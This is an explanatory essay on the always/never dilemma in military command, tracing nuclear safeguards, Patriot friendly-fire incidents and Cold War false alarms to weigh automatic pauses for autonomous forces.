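# The always/never dilemma for automated military restraint

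## What are the always/never dilemma and an automatic military pause?

The always/never dilemma is a problem of military command. A state wants its weapons always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use and never to fire by accident or on anyone else's initiative. These demands are in tension because many precautions against wrongful use also slow or block rightful use. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the dilemma in a 1992 book about American nuclear weapons. It also applies to a newer proposal, the automatic military pause, which would suspend or narrow what autonomous forces may do as soon as events meet a preset condition, without waiting for a person to decide.

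Air defence crews face the same dilemma on a smaller scale. In March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery detected a British Tornado jet returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Patriot is a highly automated ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. According to The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army article, the battery classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and destroyed it under self-defence rules of engagement. Both crewmen died. If the jet had really been a missile and the battery had held fire, the missile could have destroyed the battery's radar and perhaps killed its soldiers.

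Patriot commanders in that war had little time to wait for certainty. The Arms Control Association reported that one Iraqi rocket, the short-range FROG-7, flew so briefly that they had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage it. A US Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today that Patriots destroyed nine real missiles (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

But there were far more friendly aircraft in the sky than enemy missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine missile attacks that Patriots might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of combat. Patriots shot down two friendly planes, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, or about one error in 20,000 sorties. The true rate was higher, since many of those sorties never passed near a Patriot. On these figures,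 Patriots destroyed eleven targets, two of them friendly. When real attacks are rare, even a very small error rate produces a large share of wrong shots.

The opposite failure had come twelve years earlier, on 25 February 1991, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The Army had already modified the software to improve the system's accuracy, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after the attack (The Register, 2004).

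### Two demands on one force

Feaver set out the dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over the American nuclear arsenal. "Always" meant that the weapons, and the communications linking them to decision-makers, had to survive an attack for long enough to retaliate. "Never" could fail in three ways. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) summarises two of them from Feaver's book. An accidental use is a launch that nobody intended, caused by sloppy handling or faulty design. An unauthorised use is a deliberate one by military personnel who lack permission, either to subvert the chain of command or, in the case of field commanders, to prevent a defeat they see coming. The third, which Arceneaux mentions only in passing, is use by a third party.

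Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents and near-accidents in the US nuclear force, restated the problem a year later in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Milan transcribes the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Sagan wrote that politicians had asked the military commands "to do the impossible". They wanted forces ready to strike a huge range of Soviet targets on any day of the year, at a moment's notice, even after a catastrophic nuclear attack on the United States. They also wanted there never to be a serious weapon accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorised use. Sagan thought the commands had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone had a right to expect. He attributed the failures he found to limits on how safe any organisation can be, rather than to incompetence. If he is right, better people and stricter drills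 will not remove the dilemma.

Engineers also use the phrase, but more narrowly. In *Always/Never*, Sandia National Laboratories' documentary about its own history, weapon designers apply it to the bomb itself, which must work if called upon and must not detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. Feaver's version covers the whole chain of people and messages that control the bomb, where the two demands conflict most clearly. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives an example for each side. If leaders let commanders use nuclear weapons without a fresh order (predelegation), the force can respond faster, but fewer people can stop a mistaken response. Close oversight of every step keeps those safeguards, but a surprise attack that kills the leaders or cuts their communications may leave the force unable to respond.

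Later retellings tend to omit a third demand. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe a "trilemma" in which nuclear weapons must also stay under far stricter civilian control than ordinary arms. Some measures that serve civilian control make the other two demands harder to reconcile. Feaver and Geers write that many measures for one side of the basic conflict posed risks for the other, but not that all did.

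The Tornado case doesn't fit neatly into Feaver's categories. The battery misidentified the aircraft, and the rules of engagement allowed it to fire. Nobody mishandled a weapon or defied the chain of command, and no third party fired. For automated forces, then, "never" must also cover acts that the rules permit but that no one in authority would have wanted. Even one wrongful nuclear launch is intolerable, whereas armed forces accept some rate of error in conventional combat. Feaver and Geers make a similar point about cyber operations. They expect the dilemma not to apply there in quite the same way as it does to nuclear weapons, because the United States is under some form of cyber attack almost all the time and plainly tolerates a good deal of it.

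### Positive control, negative control and who can fire

Specialists sort the remedies by the demand they serve. Positive control covers measures that ensure an authorised order is carried out. Negative control covers measures that prevent accidental or unauthorised use, such as the permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon. These terms may have other meanings in older documents. Arceneaux warned in 2015 that writers had used them in several ways, and the US Strategic Air Command had its own definitions.

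The American military tries to put numbers on the positive side. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. It defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid launch message and take every step needed to commit the weapon. One backup radio link, from aircraft to missile silos, counts as fully satisfactory at 99 per cent connectivity and as unacceptable below 96. A separate calculation gives the chance that a warhead reaches its target:

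P(arrival) = P(survives until launch) × P(weapon system works) × P(penetrates defences) × P(clears the terrain)

All four terms assume a valid order. The product excludes the chance that the order gets through, so Hayes concludes that the overall probability of positive control is unknown. The formula also doesn't cover whether anyone issued the order properly. It can reassure a commander that the weapons will arrive, but it gives him no information about the "never" side.

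Feaver's second distinction is between assertive command, in which political leaders keep the power to fire, and delegative command, in which they pass it down to the officers who have the weapons. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, connects this to what happens when units lose contact with central command. A state that favours negative control has assertive command and builds its force to fail safe, so that units hold fire after a fault or a loss of contact. A state that favours positive control lets its force fail deadly, so that units can still attack after losing contact, which requires delegation.

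The battery that shot down the Tornado had lost contact in this sense. Brookings, citing the British defence ministry's inquiry, notes that the battery's communications suite was still in transit, so the soldiers lacked a link that might have prevented the mistake. They could still fire without it. A rule that an isolated battery must hold fire would have saved the Tornado but left the battery defenceless against an actual missile.

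Narang thinks that treating "assertive" and "delegative" as fixed labels has held the field back. Somebody at the bottom of the chain of command has to launch the weapon, so every state eventually hands over the ability to do so, and the useful question is when. Arceneaux's 2023 paper distinguishes states that delegate in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in one. It places Russia and North Korea in the early-crisis group, which it calls conditional control, and China in the late one. The evidence is thin because governments guard these arrangements closely and analysts mostly infer them from a state's wider strategy, as Narang admits. If the classification is roughly right, though, early-crisis delegation is worrying because it removes safeguards just as confusion is rising, and an adversary may interpret the preparations as the start of an attack. An automatic pause would do the opposite,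 taking freedom of action away from units during a crisis.

### Calling a timeout

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, connected the nuclear dilemma to the idea of a pause in a late-2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He started with defences like the Patriot. Since at least the 1980s, militaries have had systems with automatic modes for threats that arrive too fast for people to handle. Scharre expects this small domain of machine-speed fighting to grow until swarms of drones on both sides react to each other along a whole front. He fears a flash war, in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than humans can intervene. He took the idea from flash crashes, the sudden market collapses that trading algorithms can set off. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too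 violently, but Scharre said "there's no good way to do that in warfare."

An exchange can stop all trading at the same instant because it has authority over everyone who trades on it. No one has that authority over two armies, so each side can halt only its own forces, and must do so without knowing whether the other will halt too.

How soon this will matter is uncertain. Scharre guesses that fighting at that pace and scale is 30 or 40 years away, and even then missiles and aircraft will need time to cross distances, so an exchange of salvos might last hours. He expects cyberspace to reach that pace much sooner. Commanders may not want to fight this way at all, since he found strong support in the US military for keeping humans in control. But he worries about competition. If a rival hands decisions to machines that decide badly but quickly, competitive pressure may lead others to match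 that speed against their better judgement.

A military circuit breaker would be one side's attempt at a timeout. It trips when it starts a pause. A false trip is a pause when nothing was wrong, and a missed trip is a failure to pause when something was. The reset ends the pause and restores authority to act. Someone has to write the tripping condition in advance, which is difficult because the breaker has only the instructions its designers thought to specify. Scharre pointed out that a commander can tell a soldier to defend himself but not start a war, and trust him to work out what that means when the situation arises.

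The breaker is a negative control, so the dilemma applies fully to it. Whenever it trips, rightly or wrongly, it suspends part of the "always". The Army could have made the same choice manually after the first Patriot shootdown. After the second, Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of the system, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, that the Army should have stood the Patriots down after the first until it understood the cause. That would very probably have saved the Navy pilot, but it would also have left troops and bases without Patriot cover against any missile that arrived during the inquiry.

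In Strategic Command's calculation, a breaker adds one more factor to the product, the probability that the force is not in a false pause when a valid order comes. If, for illustration, a breaker tripped falsely twice a year and each reset took six hours, the force would be out of action for 12 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.14 per cent of the time. The chance of a false pause when a valid order comes would be higher than that, because false trips would not fall at random. A breaker triggered by sudden bursts of fire or rapid exchanges between machines will trip most often in a crisis, when a real attack is also most likely, because a real attack looks much the same to its sensors. Designers can reduce false trips by making the condition harder to meet, but the breaker will then miss more of the runaway escalations it is meant to stop.

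Credibility is how far an adversary believes that a threatened response would come. On the usual view, set out in a War on the Rocks discussion of Feaver's dilemma, it depends on retaliation being certain in all circumstances, including a surprise attack. Scharre made a similar point about nuclear command, that a rival who knows of holes in the system may take risks it would otherwise avoid. A pause that switches off part of a force on a known signal could look like such a hole, and a rival might even learn to produce the signal. Before adopting such a pause, a government would need to know whether this danger is large enough to weaken deterrence, and whether it could safely do so alone while its rivals' machines kept running.

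## How did nuclear forces try to satisfy both demands?

Nuclear forces have faced the always/never dilemma since the 1950s. No state has found a single device that meets both demands, so governments added negative and positive controls one at a time over several decades.

### Locks, keys and codes

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock deep inside the weapon, where a rogue officer or a thief would find it very hard to bypass. The earliest American versions, from around 1960, were little more than combination locks with three or four digits. The newest use twelve-digit codes and disable the weapon after a series of wrong attempts.

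PALs weaken the "always" side because crews must receive a code, and a surprise attack may destroy whoever was going to send it. American commanders resisted the locks for years, also fearing that a faulty one would disable a warhead in a crisis. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading analyst of nuclear command, said that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, got round the problem by setting the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. He said launch checklists told crews to confirm that setting until 1977. The Air Force later told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. That statement does not settle what the code was. If Blair was right, for years the locks would not have stopped anyone in the launch centres from launching the missiles without authorisation.

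The two-person rule guards against one person acting alone. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers compare the code in an incoming order with a sealed code from a safe with two locks, which neither can open alone. They must then turn their keys at the same moment, and a crew in another launch centre must do the same. On a missile submarine, the captain and the executive officer must both agree that the order is valid, and the order contains the combination to a safe that nobody on board can otherwise open. Launch therefore depends on more people being alive, reachable and willing. In the United States, the rule applies to those who carry out the order, but the president can give it without anyone's consent.

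Crews use the sealed codes to verify that an order came from someone entitled to send it. This protects against forgeries and pranks, but a genuine order sent in error would still pass the check. A valid order that arrives garbled fails the check and the crew must ignore it, so the "always" demand is not met.

None of these measures would stop a bomb from going off in a burning aircraft, so American designers also enclose the parts that fire the weapon inside a barrier against stray electricity, heat and shock. The only way through is a strong link, usually a motor-driven switch that stays open until it receives one long, fixed pattern of signals, with 24 steps in some designs and 47 in another. Designers choose a pattern that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to reproduce. They don't keep it secret because it is meant to guard against accidents, and the PAL already guards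 against unauthorized use.

A bad enough accident could still wreck the strong link and let current through. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate but that fails under less stress. It might be a capacitor that fails at a lower temperature than the strong link's switch. They place the two parts close together so that both are exposed to the same heat. In a fire, the capacitor fails before the switch does, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

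This design weakens the "always" side much less than a PAL does, because the weak link breaks only in conditions that a normal launch never produces. It can still make the weapon less reliable, since every link is one more part that has to work, and some strong links make the weapon unusable after a single wrong pattern.

### Bombers that turned back

By the late 1950s SAC feared that Soviet missiles would catch its bombers on their runways, so it wanted to get them into the air at the first plausible warning, before anyone could know whether the attack was real. Under a procedure first called Fail Safe, the bombers flew towards the Soviet Union as far as an assigned point outside its airspace. If a crew had not received a coded order to continue by then, it turned round and went home, whether headquarters had decided against war or the radio had broken.

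SAC soon renamed the procedure "positive control", meaning that a crew needed a positive order before it could attack. Specialists today would call it a negative control, because it prevents an attack unless someone authorises one, so readers who apply the modern definition to SAC's documents will take the term to mean the opposite of what SAC intended. General Horace Wade, who had served under SAC's commander Thomas Power, still used the older sense when he later recalled worrying about Power's hold over the force "before we had real positive control", apparently meaning before coded locks.

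The procedure helped the "always" side in one respect, since bombers in the air could survive an attack on their bases. But an enemy that destroyed or jammed SAC's transmitters could have made the surviving bombers turn back without attacking. The flights also carried risks. In April 1958 the Soviet government protested at the United Nations about nuclear-armed bombers flying towards its borders. Later, when SAC kept some bombers constantly airborne, B-52s crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Conventional explosives in their bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

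### Orders that outlast the leader

Predelegation addresses the opposite fear, that an attack might kill the president or cut him off before he could order a reply. Feaver and Geers trace the American version to May 1957, when President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in listed circumstances if there was clearly no time for the president or a stand-in to decide. Eisenhower told his defence secretary that he had written parts of the instructions himself. Between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's in the mid-1970s, up to seven senior commanders held this kind of authority, which went well beyond shooting down incoming bombers. A plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan so that the response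 could be limited to one of the two countries.

Feaver and Geers find advantages in the arrangement. It costs almost nothing compared with building communications that could survive any attack. It keeps the chain of command legal, because the instructions stand in for orders that the president would presumably have given. The alternatives looked worse. Following the constitutional line of succession is slow, and an attack might kill most of the people in it. Passing command down the military hierarchy could produce several acting presidents as links failed, recovered and failed again.

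Predelegation works only if a commander cut off from Washington can act without waiting for it to send a PAL code, so he must already hold everything he needs to issue a launch order that looks genuine. Crews further down then can't tell whether he is acting within his instructions, and the two-person rule and the sealed codes offer no protection against him. The only safeguards left are his integrity and his reading of what the president wanted. General Curtis LeMay, then head of SAC, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. Authority should return to the president as soon as contact is restored, but Feaver and Geers doubt that this would go smoothly in a fast-moving crisis.

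They consider the case stronger for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-tipped missiles that once guarded American airspace. Those missiles had only a short time to be useful, and any fired by mistake would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada rather than on Soviet territory.

Airborne command posts also serve the "always" demand, but with less loss of central control. They are meant to keep alive someone who can exercise the president's powers, rather than pass those powers down. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified papers on false warnings, records that the US Air Force converted four Boeing 747s for the president and defence secretary in the 1970s. Other commands had their own aircraft. These aircraft indirectly weaken the "never" side, because they have to take off on early warning, which may be false, and an adversary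 who sees them go may conclude that a war is starting.

Land-based missiles can't take off and wait for orders. Launch under attack means firing them after sensors report an incoming strike but before the warheads land. A Soviet intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine could take much less. According to Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, that left a president between three and seven minutes to decide. Blair argued that this option weakened an older safeguard when it entered American war plans in the late 1970s. That safeguard was the requirement to confirm that an attack was under way or had already happened. Of the American measures, launch under attack is the hardest to reconcile with "never", because the decision rests on warning data alone and the missiles can't be recalled. Critics have proposed taking the missiles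 off high alert.

Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines. Each new prime minister writes a letter of last resort to the captain of every missile submarine, and the navy locks it in a safe on board. The captain opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. No letter has become public, but by most accounts the prime minister can tell the captain to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or place the submarine under an ally's command. The letter allows an authorised response even if no leader survives. Unlike an American commander with predelegated authority, the captain may not have to decide whether to fire, but he does have to judge whether the government has gone, and a long communications failure could mislead him. The crew must also be able to launch without a code from London, and Arceneaux notes that Britain turned down American PALs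 and relied on the professionalism of its navy.

### Perimeter and its human crew

The Soviet Union also feared a strike aimed at its leaders, especially once accurate American submarine missiles had cut its warning time. In response, it built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. The best-documented part is a set of rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to missiles in their silos as they fly over the country. Soviet engineers tested the rockets between 1979 and 1986, and the system entered service in January 1985. In 2011 the head of Russia's missile forces said in a newspaper interview that Perimeter was still working.

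Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped develop Perimeter, gave the most detailed description of its logic. The system normally lies dormant until a senior official switches it on in a crisis. It then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the sensors detect a strike, the system tests its links to the General Staff. If a link still works and no further sign of attack appears for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone who can order retaliation is still alive. If every link is dead, it passes launch authority to a duty crew in a deep bunker. David Hoffman, who interviewed Soviet veterans for his book *The Dead Hand*, describes three officers there who would have to decide whether to launch the rockets. He reports that the designers had also drawn up a fully automatic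 version but thought it was crazy.

Other insiders contradict this account and one another. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that the system would launch everything automatically. The same year, General Andrian Danilevich said that the military had considered such a device and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, another official, said that his side had designed the automatic version but that Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party defence adviser, said that the system was operational by the early 1980s but not completely automatic. Some of them may have been describing different designs. Most later accounts describe a human crew, but outsiders can't confirm this while Russia keeps the files closed.

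Even on that reading, the crew may have had little room for judgment. Officers would decide in a sealed bunker, with every instrument indicating a nuclear strike and no superior to consult. The National Security Archive cites Hoffman's report that Blair was uneasy about leaving launch orders to a few people with so much automation around them. Yarynich saw a benefit in Perimeter, which a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch on and then wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. If leaders trusted this fail-deadly device, it would have made a hasty launch less likely, but nobody outside the Soviet command can check whether they did.

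### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Warning systems had to be sensitive enough to catch a real attack, so they produced frequent false signals. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers at the main command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and 147 more about readings that might have meant a threat to North America. Four warnings went up to the next level, a threat assessment conference with senior officers, and none reached the final level, which brings in the president.

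One of the four came on 3 October 1979, when a coastal radar reported a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning. It left him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much worse. Screens at all four main command posts showed an all-out Soviet attack. The pattern matched what operators expected from a real strike, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Bomber crews went to their planes, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. But neither the radars nor the satellites detected an attack. The Union of Concerned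 Scientists says it took six minutes for the satellites to fail to confirm the attack. The National Security Archive says the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which runs the warning system, reached its verdict after eight. Relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time, which made officers more willing to doubt what they saw.

The cause was a test program simulating an attack, which had somehow reached the live displays. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault and that he couldn't say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then built a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor.

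The alarms of June 1980 are the best documented. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed them from declassified papers in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then 200 of them 18 seconds later. Within about two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD gave an all-clear at 2.28, but at 2.31 SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles at 2.37, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

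Hart and Goldwater found that within minutes every command post had judged the data false, because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers didn't fit any pattern an attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different data. Yet at 2.49 the Pentagon duty officer raised the alarm to a threat assessment conference. The senators say he did so to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the conference's procedures, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false reading.

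Three days later NORAD put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault, and the missiles reappeared. SAC started its engines again, although it already knew that the system was faulty. The conference call ended after four minutes, but SAC took another 13 to stand down. (A White House aide's call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, reporting some 2,200 missiles also belongs to one of these alarms. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection places it in November 1979, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980.)

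Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet warning bunker south of Moscow when satellites reported an American missile and then four more (Sweeney, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, 2022). Relations were tense, with new American missiles about to arrive in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Petrov had learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites, which had entered service the year before without being fully ready (Russia Matters, *Nuclear Near Miss*, 2018). Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual (Physics Today). Petrov reported a false alarm, though he later recalled that 23 minutes passed before he could be sure.

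Blair and Podvig disagree about how much depended on Petrov. Blair thought that Soviet leaders, told of an attack and given a couple of minutes, would have retaliated. Podvig doubts it, because several layers of command stood between Petrov and any decision, and because, in his view, Soviet plans required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before anyone launched. He thinks Petrov made a brave and correct call that other people would probably have made later.

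### When a safeguard causes the alarm

The June alarms began with a safeguard, a constant stream of messages that NORAD sent to the other command posts to show that the line was working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A chip worth less than 50 cents failed and randomly replaced some zeros with twos. Without the line check, the faulty chip would have had no dummy warnings to corrupt, and Podvig calls the feature "a new point of failure". NORAD also had no way of seeing what it was sending, so its own screens showed no attack while SAC's showed incoming missiles.

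Scott Sagan had argued in *The Limits of Safety* that this is a general hazard, because adding safeguards makes a system more complicated and its parts can then interact in ways that nobody planned. In his most memorable case, from the Cuban missile crisis, an alarm meant to protect nuclear forces from sabotage nearly sent nuclear weapons into the air. One night in October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

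American officials drew a more comforting lesson from their false alarms. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the president to expect more of them but said that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable step. Hart and Goldwater agreed, writing that the electronics had failed but people had judged correctly. Sagan objected that officials blamed cheap chips and misplaced tapes when the fault lay in the system's design. He also thought luck had played a part. Nervous officers might have launched the bombers if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night or if there had been a crisis.

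Podvig also points out that SAC's officers could see direct satellite and radar data showing no attack and still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. Their checklists covered how to respond to a threat, but not what to do when a display made no sense. As one of the fixes, SAC ordered its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. People stopped the alarm in 1979, 1980 and 1983, but each time they had a second set of sensors that disagreed with the first and a few minutes to consult it. Crediting "human judgement" alone is misleading, because an officer with one screen and no time would have had little to base a judgement on.

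### Handing over authority early or late

These alarms came in peacetime, when most safeguards were in place. Arceneaux examines states that remove safeguards as a crisis begins, using Russia as his main example. If an enemy came near one of Moscow's red lines, he expects Russia to start moving warheads out of central storage and removing technical locks before the line was crossed. Officers in the field would then be able to fire without authorization. Western intelligence would probably notice the preparations, and Western leaders might strike first to prevent a launch. Russian commanders might fire to avoid losing their weapons. On this argument, the risk of nuclear use rises well before any leader decides on it.

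The standard objection to tight control is that it tempts the other side to attack the leadership, since one strike there may disarm the whole force. Arceneaux accepts much of this. He calls late delegation the least dangerous arrangement in a crisis, but he grants that a state with vulnerable command links is under pressure to use its weapons early. Central control might therefore cause the hasty use it is supposed to prevent.

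Which danger is greater depends on whether a rival could destroy the leadership in one blow, and on whether the leadership thinks so. A state with survivable submarines and several ways of reaching them can wait to delegate. North Korea, which faces far stronger conventional forces and fears an attempt to overthrow its regime, may not believe it can wait. No nuclear-armed state has suffered a decapitating strike, so both arguments rest on reasoning about incentives. The false alarms give Arceneaux some indirect support because they show that trained crews take steps on bad data even in calm periods. Leaders who delegated early would be relying on such crews when tension was high and the locks were off.

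### From launch orders to autonomous forces

Several of these lessons apply to machines with little change. A system that can act on a warning should check it against a sensor that works on a different physical principle, as American warning officers did with infrared satellites and radar. Test messages should never look like real ones. The first response to an alarm should be easy for commanders to reverse, as SAC's orders to start engines and to shut them down both were. Anyone who hands over authority should also settle in advance how it will be returned, which was never done convincingly under predelegation.

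Requiring a human to make the final decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once headed the Pentagon's AI centre, welcomes the agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* but worries about what informs those decisions. He expects AI in sensors, intelligence analysis and conventional weapons to shape what leaders believe, sometimes without their knowledge. People under pressure also tend to trust machines too much. In June 1980 an officer could telephone NORAD and ask what its sensors had detected. Podvig notes that such a call may settle nothing if the people who answer don't know how an algorithm produced the picture on the screen.

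The biggest difference between nuclear forces and autonomous units is time. Shanahan points out that leaders may have only minutes to make a nuclear decision, but may also have days or weeks. The false alarms lasted long enough for people at several command posts to compare their information. Hart and Goldwater's figures work out to about seven conferences a day across the whole American warning system, and officers could discuss each one. Autonomous units on both sides of a front could generate that many doubtful readings in seconds. At that pace, the two-person rule wouldn't work for each shot, though two people could still control the switch that allows a unit to fire on its own.

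A loss of contact is also harder to interpret for a drone than it was for SAC's bombers. SAC could have its bombers turn back if they received no attack order because it expected its radios to work in peacetime, when a mistaken launch was the main danger. Jamming is routine in modern combat, so an enemy could easily remove a drone from the battle if it went home whenever it lost contact. But a drone that kept fighting would lack the protection that SAC's rule provided. There is also no obvious equivalent of the weak link, a part designed to fail in a fire and disable the weapon, because runaway escalation produces no signal as distinctive as the heat of a burning aircraft.

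No nuclear crew has received a real order to attack since 1945, so nobody knows how reliably nuclear forces would meet the "always" demand, and the evidence on the "never" demand comes from a handful of accidents. Autonomous defences engage or hold fire far more often, so their operators can count the mistakes and adjust the settings, provided the early mistakes are small enough to survive.

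## What became of proposals to let nuclear forces wait or abort?

An automatic pause would have to hold back forces that are already fighting or about to fight. Its closest precedents are proposals to destroy a nuclear missile after a mistaken launch, to make missiles slower to launch, and to order retaliation that leaders could still cancel. All three are meant to give whoever has to judge a warning more time, ranging from minutes to weeks.

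According to *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997), a land-based missile takes about 25 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine in the North Atlantic could reach Moscow in about 15. Russian procedures therefore allowed less than 15 minutes, with a few minutes each to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. According to *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016), American warning crews have three or four minutes to decide whether an alarm is genuine.

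On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw an unidentified rocket rising off Norway, and officials activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, the first time anyone had done so in an emergency. The rocket was a scientific probe sent to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the right people. Officers needed about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea, which left only a few minutes before the deadline for a response.

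Another ten minutes would have given those officers a safer margin, but they would still have had to guess from radar tracks whether the attack was real. A delay of several hours makes a bigger difference because it outlasts the missiles' flight, so officers would know whether any warheads had exploded.

### Destroying a missile in flight

During a test launch, a safety officer can blow up a missile that strays off course. Operational nuclear missiles have no device for this. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed adding one. He pointed out that in a 1971 agreement on accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union had each already promised to make every effort to destroy a weapon involved in an accidental or unauthorised incident, or render it harmless. Neither country had a way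 to do this once a missile had been launched.

In Frankel's design, sensors near the silos and early-warning satellites would report every launch to a control centre. If nobody had authorised the launch, the people entitled to order one would decide whether to abort it. If they chose to abort, a satellite would relay a coded signal and the warhead would blow up in space. Destroying the missile while its engines still burned would be simpler, but officials would probably need more time to work out what had happened.

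The target country also had to believe that the warhead was harmless. Disarming it by radio would be the cheapest method, but a government watching it approach would have no reason to believe it had been disarmed. Frankel therefore wanted an explosion that the target country's sensors could confirm, and immediate notice of the missile's position and path so that the country would know where to look.

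The main objection was that an enemy might obtain the destruct signal. Eric Schlosser, in a passage quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, an article on a company website, wrote that Strategic Air Command refused to fit destruct devices to operational missiles because it feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to detonate them all in flight. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Air Force and the Navy were still saying such devices would make their missiles vulnerable. A stolen destruct signal would work from a distance, perhaps against many missiles at once, whereas a thief with the code for a permissive action link would still have to get hold of the weapon.

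Frankel thought that engineers could make the codes practically impossible to guess. They could also change them regularly and store them in separate places, so that one theft would expose only part of the force. He admitted that no principle could reduce the risk of espionage to zero, and quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as saying, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." To address this, he proposed a second signal that leaders could use to switch off the destruct mechanism permanently once they had irrevocably decided on war.

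This answer doesn't cover the device's most attractive use. Frankel suggested that a president could fire some missiles on warning, use about 20 minutes of their flight to find out whether the attack was real, and destroy them if it wasn't. The missiles would have to keep accepting the destruct signal during that time. If the attack was real, the enemy would have the most reason to send the signal during those same minutes.

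In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a Sandia report mostly written in 1998, Karas (2001) expected the device to give commanders only a few extra minutes. The other side might see the launch and fire back before it could confirm that the missiles were gone. Frankel's immediate notice might be enough for one stray missile, but it is hard to imagine a government holding fire on such a promise while hundreds of missiles approached.

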